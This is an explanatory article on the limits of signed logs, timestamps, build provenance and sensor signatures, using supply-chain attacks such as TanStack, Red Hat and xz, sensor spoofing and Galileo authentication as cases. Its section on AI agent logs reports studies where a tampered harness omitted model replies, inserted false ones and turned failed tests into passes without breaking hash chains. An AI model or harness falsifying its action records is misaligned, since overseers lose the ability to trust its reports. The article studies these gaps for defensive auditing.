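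Witnesses were only partly in service by mid-2026. Valsorda has built a server that distributes public keys and protects against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. Its clients check inclusion proofs themselves instead of relying on a log's signed promise. According to Transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team was running a staging witness and still preparing one for production. IPng Networks, a network operator, offers a test witness that it plans to support until December 2029. Geomys, which runs a staging witness, warns that users may well encounter bugs and that its monitoring doesn't page anyone.

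### The date of an entry

Log entries usually include a time, but the writer can put any time in that field. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed ways to stop people from backdating or postdating a document, even with the timestamping service's help. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), to show that a document existed before some moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. Showing that it was created after some moment requires the document to report an event that nobody could have predicted.

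A published Merkle root can serve as the observable event. Nobody can feasibly write a new document to fit a root that is already public, so a document with a valid inclusion proof must have existed when the root was published. A random beacon is a public service that releases a new random number at regular intervals, and each number works like a nonce that everyone receives at once. The writer can copy one of these numbers into the document to serve as the unpredictable event.

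Suppose the driver writes a report that contains the beacon value from 9:00, and at 9:10 witnesses sign a root that covers the report. The driver must have finished the report within those ten minutes. If the driver wrote that the cargo was at 5°C at 3:00, the two timestamps don't show whether that is true, and the driver may have invented the figure at 9:05.

Timestamps help when a signature scheme breaks. An attacker can then backdate a false log, but can't get its hash into a root that other people saved before the break. A genuine log covered by such a root therefore keeps its value as evidence, as long as the hash function remains secure and trustworthy copies of the root survive.

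### False entries

A hash or signature protects a false entry as well as a true one. The Internet Engineering Task Force acknowledges this in its standard for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). SCITT extends Certificate Transparency's approach to signed statements in general. An issuer signs a statement, such as a test report on a program, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.

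Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, write that issuers can make false statements intentionally or by mistake, and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The service that keeps the log may be unable to read a statement, because issuers may encrypt them. A service that does read them could reject a vaccine temperature of 500°C as absurd, but it can't tell a false reading of 5°C from a true one. By default, a reader also can't assume that the log lists statements in the order issuers made them, because issuers sign statements before submitting them.

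Registration makes issuers accountable. An issuer can add a correction to its statement, and other issuers can contradict it, but the original remains in the log. If a pharmacist later finds that the vaccine was spoiled, the company that signed the 5°C readings can't withdraw them. This may deter a company from lying, but only if it expects somebody to discover the truth by other means.

### Missing events

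Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

The proof compares two possible histories of a firm that claims a person approved every external email its AI agent sent. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log's bytes, signatures and checkpoints are the same in both histories, so any method that reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

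The claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. An auditor can disprove it with a single unapproved email, as long as they have a complete and independent record of approvals to check the email against. Proving it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

Sequence numbers can sometimes provide evidence that a record is missing. Suppose the thermometer numbers each reading before signing it. If the truck's computer discards reading 212, the log jumps from 211 to 213, and the computer can't renumber the rest without the thermometer's key. If the computer assigns the numbers itself, it can discard a reading before numbering it and leave no gap. A fixed schedule also helps, because the dispatcher will notice if there is no reading for 10:14. But the cargo door can open at any time, so if the record of an opening is missing, the log looks the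 same as if the door had stayed shut.

Another method is reconciliation, which compares records that two parties kept separately. Financial auditors do this when they check a company's books against confirmations from its customers. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's log with an independent record to find entries missing from either one. In their invented example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it didn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which. Reconciliation can't reveal an event that is missing from both records, and such a gap is more likely if both recorders depend on the same equipment.

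A stricter approach requires an action to be logged before it can take effect. If browsers reject certificates that lack a log's signed timestamp, a certificate authority gains little by issuing one in secret. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn relying parties not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A warehouse could install a door that opens only after a log has returned a receipt. This works if every action has to pass through a gate that enforces the rule and nobody can get around it. An entry made in advance also shows only that someone requested the action, so the log needs a second entry for the outcome. Most physical changes don't pass through any gate. The depot can turn away a truck that has no log, but vaccine can warm up without being logged.

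### Logs of AI agents' actions

AI agents are language models that act by calling software tools, for example to edit files or send emails. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log too.

Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed, the checks it passed, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. In tests that mostly used synthetic workloads, it took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. These amounts are small compared with what most tool calls use, so speed is no reason to omit tamper evidence.

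Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of the system's goals. The recorder sits in the gateway, so it misses any action that doesn't go through there. For example, it might log a command that starts a script but miss the web requests that the script then makes. They suggest running the gateway in a TEE, so that outsiders could use attestation to verify that the genuine recorder was in place. Outsiders would still need evidence that the agent had no other route to the outside world.

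*Mandato* (2026) describes another system that chains and timestamps every decision about an agent's calls, and claims that auditors can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that auditors can do this only for calls that reached the system.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a harness's own log can be trusted. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and modified the harness to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

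Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, its log was missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal which logs had been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. The best-performing model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

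An independent record worked much better. The team placed a second recorder outside the harness to log every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program checked this record and the harness's log against each other. On 84 runs for which the team had fixed the rules in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs.

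The second recorder needed to cover both the messages and the processes. In a further test, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes before the model received them, so the harness's log and the recorded messages contained the same false results. The process record included each test's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. But an exit code is still only a program's own report. If a program were meant to close the truck's cargo door, an exit code for success would not show that the door had closed.

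The comparison can detect omissions only if the harness can't bypass the second recorder. In the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues enforced this with a restricted network whose only exit was through the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded by any other route. They also assumed that the operator was honest, since an operator who controls both records can make them agree. To check this assumption, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the second record exactly. An auditor can use such copies to check the records of an operator who may be dishonest, but they cover only the model calls, not what the tools did afterwards.

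## What does verified build provenance prove about software?

Remote attestation can show that the truck's computer loaded a program whose hash matches a reference value, but not how the publisher produced that program. A build turns source code into the files that people install, for example by compiling or bundling the code. An attacker who tampers with the build can put malicious code into those files without changing the source code that reviewers read. Intruders did this at the software company SolarWinds by planting a program on the build system that altered each release.

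Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. The main standard for it is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA).

Provenance adds evidence that a registry's own signature cannot supply. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the signature of a registry, the public site that distributes packages, shows only that a file matches what someone uploaded. If an attacker uploads malware with a stolen password, the registry signs it as it would a genuine release.

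### From source code to installation

Suppose the truck's logging program uses a small open-source library that converts the probe's raw signal into degrees. The library's developers keep its source code on GitHub and distribute it through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A new version goes through seven steps:

1. A developer saves a change as a commit. Git, the program that keeps the project's history, identifies the commit by a hash that covers all the source files and the earlier history.
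2. GitHub Actions, a build service, starts a temporary machine and follows the instructions in a workflow file from the repository. The result is the archive that npm will distribute.
3. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that lists the repository, the workflow file and the branch (the line of development that the build started from).
4. The workflow creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to a certification authority run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow for about ten minutes.
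5. The workflow signs a provenance statement with the temporary key. The statement pairs the archive's hash with the repository, commit, workflow and build service.
6. Sigstore adds the signature to a public transparency log, which uses a Merkle tree.
7. The truck's software team installs the package. The npm program checks the archive's hash automatically, and a separate command checks the provenance.

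The statement in step 5 uses a format from in-toto, a framework for signed claims about the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is one or more files with their hashes, and a predicate, which is the claim about them. SLSA defines the predicate for builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this predicate can also hold the build's parameters, environment variables and the hashes of its dependencies, the other packages it uses.

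Because Sigstore uses temporary keys, a build server doesn't need to store a long-lived signing key that an intruder could copy. The certificate expires quickly, so anyone checking the signature later needs a trustworthy timestamp to confirm that the workflow signed before it expired. As with website certificates, developers can search Sigstore's log for signatures they didn't make.

npm can accept the identity token in place of a password, an arrangement called trusted publishing. Since July 2025, packages published this way get provenance by default.

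Each check answers a different question:

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Archive's hash | Is this the file that the registry lists for this version? |
| Registry's signature | Did npm accept this file under this name? |
| Sigstore certificate | Which workflow's identity token did the key's holder present? |
| Signature on the provenance | Did the key's holder sign this statement about this file? |
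| Proof from the log | Can other people find this signature in the public log? |
| Comparison with the user's policy | Are the repository, workflow and branch the ones the user expected? |

The user has to supply the expected values for the last check. Without them, valid provenance from a stranger's repository would pass too.

### The SLSA Build levels

SLSA defines three build levels. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, though the software's producer may write it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key where the build's own code can't reach it. Users have to trust each project's developers at Level 2, because a developer who can influence the build can compromise it, but at Level 3 they mainly have to trust the build service.

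The specification doesn't cover code quality or whether the producer is honest. A package's level also doesn't reflect the levels of its dependencies, so a Level 3 package can have a dependency with no provenance.

### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that each package received two malicious versions, a few minutes apart. The malware stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed it, and used them to infect more packages. In its response to the attack, the SLSA project counted more than 170 affected packages. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the attack, reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*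 (2026) that the intrusion had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account of the attack. A day earlier, an attacker had copied one of TanStack's repositories and proposed a seemingly harmless change. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the code in such proposals with the privileges of the project's own repository. The attacker's code used these privileges to put altered files into a cache, a store of components that workflows share to save time. When maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code inside the genuine build. That code copied the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, without the attacker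 stealing an npm password or editing the release workflow.

The provenance correctly listed GitHub's hosted build service, TanStack's repository, and the release workflow on the main branch. In BAN logic terms, GitHub had jurisdiction over statements about which workflow was running. But users wanted to know whether the packages contained only what TanStack's source code would produce. They did not, and GitHub hadn't vouched that they did.

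A policy that compared the build service, repository and workflow with the expected ones would therefore have accepted the malware. There was an unusual sign outside the provenance, because both workflow runs published packages but ended in failure after the malware accidentally broke the project's tests. The SLSA project suggests an alert for that combination. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, and TanStack acknowledged that it might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests had passed.

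### The dispute over Level 3

Several reports described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that the build platform did not meet Level 3. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent a build from putting false entries into another build's cache, reaching the platform's secrets, or influencing a later build's environment, and the attack did all three. The project rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which doesn't require isolation.

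This reply is right about the label. The isolation rules predate the attack, so the project wasn't changing the standard to excuse a failure. A platform that followed those rules would have kept the altered cache out of the release build. The TanStack attack is therefore evidence for the value of Level 3.

The reply is less useful for deciding whether to install a package. A valid signature doesn't show that a platform isolates its builds, so someone must examine the platform's design and decide which level to assign to its signatures. Several publications got this wrong for one of the world's most widely used build services, and it is unrealistic to expect ordinary users to do better. On GitHub, developers can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. The SLSA project acknowledges that users must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

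Level 3 also doesn't prohibit the unsafe workflow that ran a stranger's code, and that workflow could have leaked other secrets without touching the cache. In June 2026, GitHub changed a standard component so that, in the most common cases, workflows of this kind no longer fetch code from outsiders' proposals (GitHub, 2026). Later that month, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache.

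A more ambitious remedy is to run the build in a trusted execution environment, so that remote attestation covers the build machine as well. *Kettle* (2026) describes such a system and lists attacks that it doesn't address, including malicious source code, malicious dependencies and physical attacks on the hardware. If the source contains a backdoor, the system will still build it and record the commit it came from, and the attestation will identify the code without showing whether it is malicious.

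### The Red Hat compromise

On June 1, 2026, three weeks after the TanStack attack, attackers published malicious versions of packages that Red Hat, a maker of business software, uses for one of its web interfaces. This time the provenance recorded a source that nobody had reviewed. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the intrusion to a GitHub account that attackers took over through a malicious code-editor extension. Red Hat found 32 compromised packages. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports roughly 90 or more malicious versions.

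Changes to the main branch of Red Hat's repositories needed another person's review, so the attackers used the stolen account to create temporary branches instead, each with a counterfeit release workflow. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) found that this workflow requested an identity token and ran a hidden program that published the packages.

npm accepted them because trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that a project can restrict publishing to certain branches with an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity inferred from the attack's success that Red Hat hadn't used it.

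Unlike the TanStack provenance, the Red Hat provenance gave users a reason for suspicion. For one malicious package, it lists a branch called oidc-61fff775, which existed for about a second. Anyone who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the package.

Such a check is harder to apply across thousands of projects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the full identity on a package's certificate changes. The rule raised alerts for 75.8% of 165 packages with at least two releases signed this way, mainly because the identity includes the branch or tag, and many projects make a new tag (a named marker on a commit) for every release. Ignoring branches and tags cut the figure to 13.9%, but would also have let Red Hat's temporary branches through. Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any tag but still checking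 branches. That version still raised alerts for 48.1% of the npm packages, and an attacker who can create a branch can often create a tag too.

SLSA's newest version adds a Source Track, in which the source control system records whether a commit went through the required review. A user who demanded this evidence along with build provenance could have rejected the Red Hat packages without knowing the name of the right branch.

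### Later attacks in 2026

Attackers kept publishing malware with genuine provenance. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that were released through the projects' own trusted publishers.

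In October, researchers described a weakness in trusted publishing itself. npm had tied each project's publishing permission to the repository's name instead of its permanent ID, so a stranger who acquired an abandoned name could also gain the permission. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages. According to Nesbitt, npm now cancels permissions that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

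Staged publishing, a newer option on npm, holds a release until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends letting workflows submit releases for approval but not publish them directly, and the approval button stays disabled until a malware scan finishes. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, but maintainers have to turn it on. They also have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult if the release has the expected name and arrives at a plausible time.

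### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Independent organisations can then check a release by building it themselves and comparing hashes.

Suppose two outside groups rebuild the truck's temperature library and both get the same hash as the file on npm. If each of the three builders has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. So if something is wrong with the file, tampering by a single builder is very unlikely to be the cause. The SLSA project notes that a clean rebuild would not have matched the poisoned TanStack packages.

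Agreement among builders is weaker evidence if they share a source of error, such as a compiler with a backdoor, just as agreement among oracles is weaker evidence if they republish the same feed. The builders also start from the same source code, so honest builders will reproduce any mistake or backdoor in it.

Rebuilding is also difficult because the outsider has to work out which commit, tools and instructions the developers used. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries automatically. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published package only in details that don't affect how the code runs. For npm packages that had no provenance but did link to a public repository, their system completed 50.9% of the rebuilds, and 52.9% of those matched, so an outsider could verify only about 27%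 of these packages. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, the equivalent figure was about 65%, partly because packages there contain source information.

About 53% of npm packages with provenance were verified, but the provenance itself contributed little to that share. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the share verified by 1.5 percentage points on npm and by at most 3.6 points on any registry. Most of the difference between packages with and without provenance arises because projects that publish it also tend to have tidier build practices.

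Most of the mismatches that Solarin and colleagues examined had ordinary causes. In one case, the developers used version 3.2.3 of a build tool and the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code. Some release workflows edit the source before publishing, so the provenance lists the commit that started the workflow rather than the one that produced the package. Because so many mismatches are innocent, a failed comparison is only weak evidence of an attack. Better records of tool versions and source edits would make real tampering easier to detect.

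### The xz backdoor

A trusted maintainer can defeat these checks, as happened with xz, a set of compression tools for Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz in 2021 and gradually gained the authority to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor that could let its author run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

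The attacker had hidden the malicious code in the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The script that extracted it and added it to the build appeared only in the release archives. Such archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so the difference wasn't suspicious by itself.

The xz release archives had valid signatures from a legitimate maintainer. A Linux distribution that rebuilt xz from one of these archives would have reproduced the backdoor, and two distributions using the same tools could have got identical hashes. Building from the repository would have left the malicious code dormant, and a careful comparison of the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra script. Requiring the project's build service to make all release archives would also have blocked this route.

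The attacker could have responded by putting the script in the repository too. Every archive would then have matched its source, and only a reviewer who understood the script could have stopped the attack. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, but a small volunteer project may not have a second person with enough time or knowledge.

### Thompson's compiler and diverse double-compiling

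Even a careful review of all the source code can miss a backdoor in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, or binary. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Because this change would be visible in the compiler's source code, the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. After building this compiler once, the attacker restores the clean source. Anyone who then uses the altered binary to compile the clean source gets another altered binary. Independent rebuilders who all start with the altered compiler will get the same hash and the same backdoor.

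David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, published in 2005 and developed further in a 2009 dissertation, can detect this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a different compiler, uses the resulting program to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary.

The first result won't match the suspect compiler, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But if both compilers translate code faithfully, the first result behaves as the source specifies, so it should produce the same instructions as the suspect compiler when it compiles the source again. The table shows this for a suspect compiler that its developers built with itself.

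| Case | Suspect binary | First result | Final result | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compilers honest | Clean | Clean, with different instructions | Clean | Yes |
| Suspect has the backdoor | Altered | Clean, with different instructions | Clean | No |
| Both have the same backdoor | Altered | Altered, with different instructions | Altered | Yes |

A match is misleading if the second compiler contains the same backdoor as the first, or another that affects this source code in the same way. The second compiler can have unrelated bugs or be very slow, so a tester can choose an obscure one that an attacker is unlikely to have altered. Both compilations must also be reproducible, and the computer and the comparison program must be trustworthy. If these conditions hold, a match shows that the suspect binary corresponds to its source. The tester still has to read that source, because a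 backdoor written openly in it would not prevent a match.

### Blocked substitutions and faster tracing

Provenance is most useful against an attacker who can upload a package but can't run the project's build. The SLSA specification gives the example of Codecov, a software-testing company. An attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that Codecov's users downloaded. Provenance would have shown that the replacement hadn't come from the expected build.

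Santos-Grueiro measured how well missing provenance reveals such substitutions. pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release had. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and tested pnpm's rule on the 41 malicious releases involved. The rule flagged 17 releases from five attacks, all on packages whose earlier releases had provenance or similar evidence.

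A prepared attacker could have avoided most of these refusals. In 13 of the 17 cases, the attacker could have used provenance from a repository they controlled, because pnpm's rule checks only that provenance exists. In two more, the attacker could have replaced the project's trusted publisher. Requiring provenance from the project's own repository would close the first gap.

The rule also blocked legitimate software. It prevented installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand without provenance.

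A delay would have caught more of the malware. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. pnpm's rule flagged the other five, so the two measures together would have stopped them all. This protection depends on somebody else finding the malware during the delay, and on attackers continuing to publish without provenance.

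Many packages have no provenance to check. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of npm packages with regular releases, 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a broader selection had provenance. Solarin and colleagues looked at whole registries, including many inactive packages, and found evidence of this kind for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

Provenance can also speed up the investigation of an attack it didn't prevent. npm removed the malicious Red Hat packages and the attackers deleted their branches, but Sigstore's log still contained the branch names and commits. BoostSecurity matched these with GitHub's activity records to connect the packages to the compromised account.

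Missing provenance can be just as informative. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The first two had valid attestations because they came from the project's own release workflow. The later two had none because the attackers uploaded them with a leaked access token. Nesbitt recounts that this difference let investigators separate the two groups. The maintainers had to fix both the workflow and the token, since fixing only one would have left the attackers another way in.

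## Why can a signed sensor reading be false?

Provenance and attestation can give the dispatcher good evidence that the thermometer runs the software its publisher built. But several pieces of hardware convert the temperature in the cargo hold into the number that software receives, and any of them can distort the reading.

### From the cargo hold to the signature

Suppose the probe contains a transducer, a component that converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, and that it produces 10 millivolts for each degree Celsius. At 5°C it outputs 50 millivolts. This voltage is an analogue signal, meaning it varies smoothly. A digitiser converts it to a number by comparing it with a fixed reference voltage and returning one count for every 0.5 millivolts, for a total of 100. The thermometer's software divides by 20 to get 5.0, and the chip signs the result.

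Each stage can go wrong by accident or because somebody interferes.

| Stage | Example of a fault | Example of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | The probe hangs in front of the cooling vent | The driver puts the probe in cold water |
| Transducer | Its output falls as it ages | A strong magnet, sound or light changes its output |
| Analogue signal | A corroded connector loses part of the voltage | Someone attaches a circuit that lowers the voltage |
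| Digitiser | Its reference voltage drifts | Someone alters the reference voltage |
| Processing | The software has a conversion error | Someone changes the calibration offset |
| Signing point | The chip signs an hour-old reading | An intruder submits an invented reading |

Later stages process a distorted signal the same way as a real change in temperature. At 9°C the transducer should deliver 90 millivolts, or 180 counts. If someone attaches a circuit that removes 40 millivolts, the digitiser correctly returns 100 counts, the software correctly computes 5.0°C, and the chip signs it. A fault can also produce a false reading. If the digitiser's reference voltage drifts 15% too high, each count stands for 0.575 millivolts, so 90 millivolts gives 156 counts and the log shows 7.8°C, just inside the vaccine's 8°C limit.

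One response is to sign the reading inside the thermometer. If the truck's computer made the first signature, the depot would have to trust the computer and the cable as well as the thermometer. The designer could also have the thermometer sign the raw count of 100, so that the depot can do the conversion itself and check the arithmetic. The depot would then need calibration data for every probe, and the manufacturer would have to protect a key in a small, cheap chip that strangers can handle.

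The digitiser is the earliest possible signing point, because it produces the first bytes.

### Sound that looks like movement

An attacker can exploit those early stages without touching the device, as a laboratory study of accelerometers showed. These chips detect movement in phones and vehicles. A typical accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device speeds up or slows down, the mass shifts, and the chip converts the shift into a voltage. Sound at the right pitch also makes the mass vibrate.

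The digitiser can make this vibration look like ordinary movement. Suppose it samples the voltage 100 times a second, and a tone makes the mass vibrate 2,000 times a second. The mass completes 20 vibrations between samples, so every sample measures it at the same point in its swing, and the record shows a steady acceleration. At 2,001 vibrations a second, the record shows a slow movement that repeats once a second. Manufacturers add filters to remove fast vibrations before sampling, but the filters don't always remove enough of them.

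In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played sounds at 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could bias the output of 15, and on 13 they achieved a stronger effect, which they call output control. With a $5 speaker, they made a Fitbit fitness tracker count steps that nobody had taken. They also steered a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer by playing a music file on the phone.

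The team traced the problem to poor filtering and amplification inside the chips, both of which manufacturers can improve. For devices already in use, they proposed sampling at random intervals, so that a steady tone no longer produces a steady false value. This works against the weaker of the two attacks.

### Magnets on tachographs

Truck tachographs have had this problem for years. EU rules limit drivers to nine hours at the wheel on most days, and the tachograph records when the truck is moving so that inspectors can check compliance. Drivers and companies that want to exceed the limit have a reason to make a moving truck look parked.

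In a digital tachograph, a motion sensor on the gearbox detects the passing teeth of a turning wheel and sends a pulse for each tooth to a recording unit in the cab. The sensor also sends an encrypted count, which the unit can compare with the number of pulses it received. A workshop pairs the sensor and the unit so that they share secret keys. If someone cuts the cable or feeds in false pulses, the two counts disagree.

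Cheats responded by putting a magnet against the sensor's housing. The sensor detects small changes in a magnetic field, and a strong magnet swamps them. The sensor then registers no teeth, sends no pulses and doesn't increase its encrypted count. The two counts agree, and the tachograph records rest while the truck travels at 80 kilometres an hour. Designers had put the encryption about as close to the transducer as possible, in the same housing, but the magnet acted on the transducer itself.

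Since October 2012, the EU has required new digital tachographs to compare the motion sensor's readings with an independent source of movement data, such as the wheel-speed sensors of the anti-lock brakes. If the two conflict, the tachograph records an event for inspectors to investigate. This makes cheating harder because the cheat has to falsify both sources consistently.

Newer "smart" tachographs also contain a satellite receiver, which records where the truck has been. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that can check the digital authentication in signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. *From Testing to Operations*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, says that road transport will benefit from "authenticated, tamper-proof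 satellite navigation data". This describes the data fairly, but the tachograph records a position, which the receiver computes partly from unsigned signal arrival times.

### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and calculates how far it has travelled. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the computed distance by that much.

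Satellites carry atomic clocks, but most receivers have cheap clocks that are slightly wrong, and the error affects every distance equally. If satellite $i$ is at $\mathbf{s}_i$, the receiver is at $\mathbf{x}$, its clock error is $b$ and the speed of light is $c$, the apparent distance is

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b.$$

The receiver has to find four unknown numbers, three for its position and one for its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

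In a simpler case, a truck is on a straight road between two radio masts that are 30 kilometres apart and transmit at the same moment. The only two unknowns are the truck's position and its clock error. If the truck is 12 kilometres from the west mast, it receives the west signal after 40 microseconds and the east signal after 60. Subtracting the east arrival time from the west gives −20 microseconds, however wrong the truck's clock is. The truck's distance from the west mast in kilometres is 15 + 0.15 × this difference, which gives 12.

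Suppose someone records both signals at kilometre 21 and replays them near the truck, loudly enough to drown out the real ones. This takes 500 microseconds.

| Signals | Delay from west mast | Delay from east mast | Difference | Computed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received directly at km 12 | 40 µs | 60 µs | −20 µs | km 12 |
| Recorded at km 21 | 70 µs | 30 µs | 40 µs | km 21 |
| Recorded at km 21, replayed to the truck | 570 µs | 530 µs | 40 µs | km 21 |

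The replay delays both signals equally, so the difference between their arrival times doesn't change. The truck's receiver computes the recording antenna's position and a clock error 500 microseconds larger than before.

The same thing happens with satellites. If the recording antenna is at $\mathbf{a}$ and the replay adds a delay of $\tau$, the apparent distances become

$$\rho_i' = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,(b + \tau).$$

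This is the original equation with $\mathbf{a}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ and a larger clock error, so the receiver cannot detect the replay without independent evidence about its clock or position. Specialists call this kind of replay meaconing.

### What Galileo signs

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) protects the navigation message, which includes the satellites' orbits, clock corrections and the system time. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025) calls it the first authentication service for civilian satellite navigation.

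A satellite has only 40 bits every two seconds for authentication, too few for a full digital signature on every message. OSNMA therefore uses short keyed hashes, called tags. The satellite sends the message with a 40-bit tag and usually discloses the secret key about 30 seconds later. The receiver then uses the key to compute the tag and checks that it matches the one it received. An attacker forging the message before the key is disclosed would have to guess the tag, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

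The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. The system's operator hashes a secret random key repeatedly to produce a long chain, $K_i = H(K_{i+1})$, and signs the last key, $K_0$. The satellites disclose the keys in the opposite order, starting near $K_0$. A receiver can check any disclosed key by hashing it until it reaches $K_0$, but nobody can run the hash backwards to find the next key.

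Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag. The receiver therefore needs another time source accurate enough to reject messages whose keys are already public. Fernandez-Hernandez gives the required accuracy as 30 to 300 seconds. This protects against old messages but does very little to verify position, since a radio wave travels 9 million kilometres in 30 seconds.

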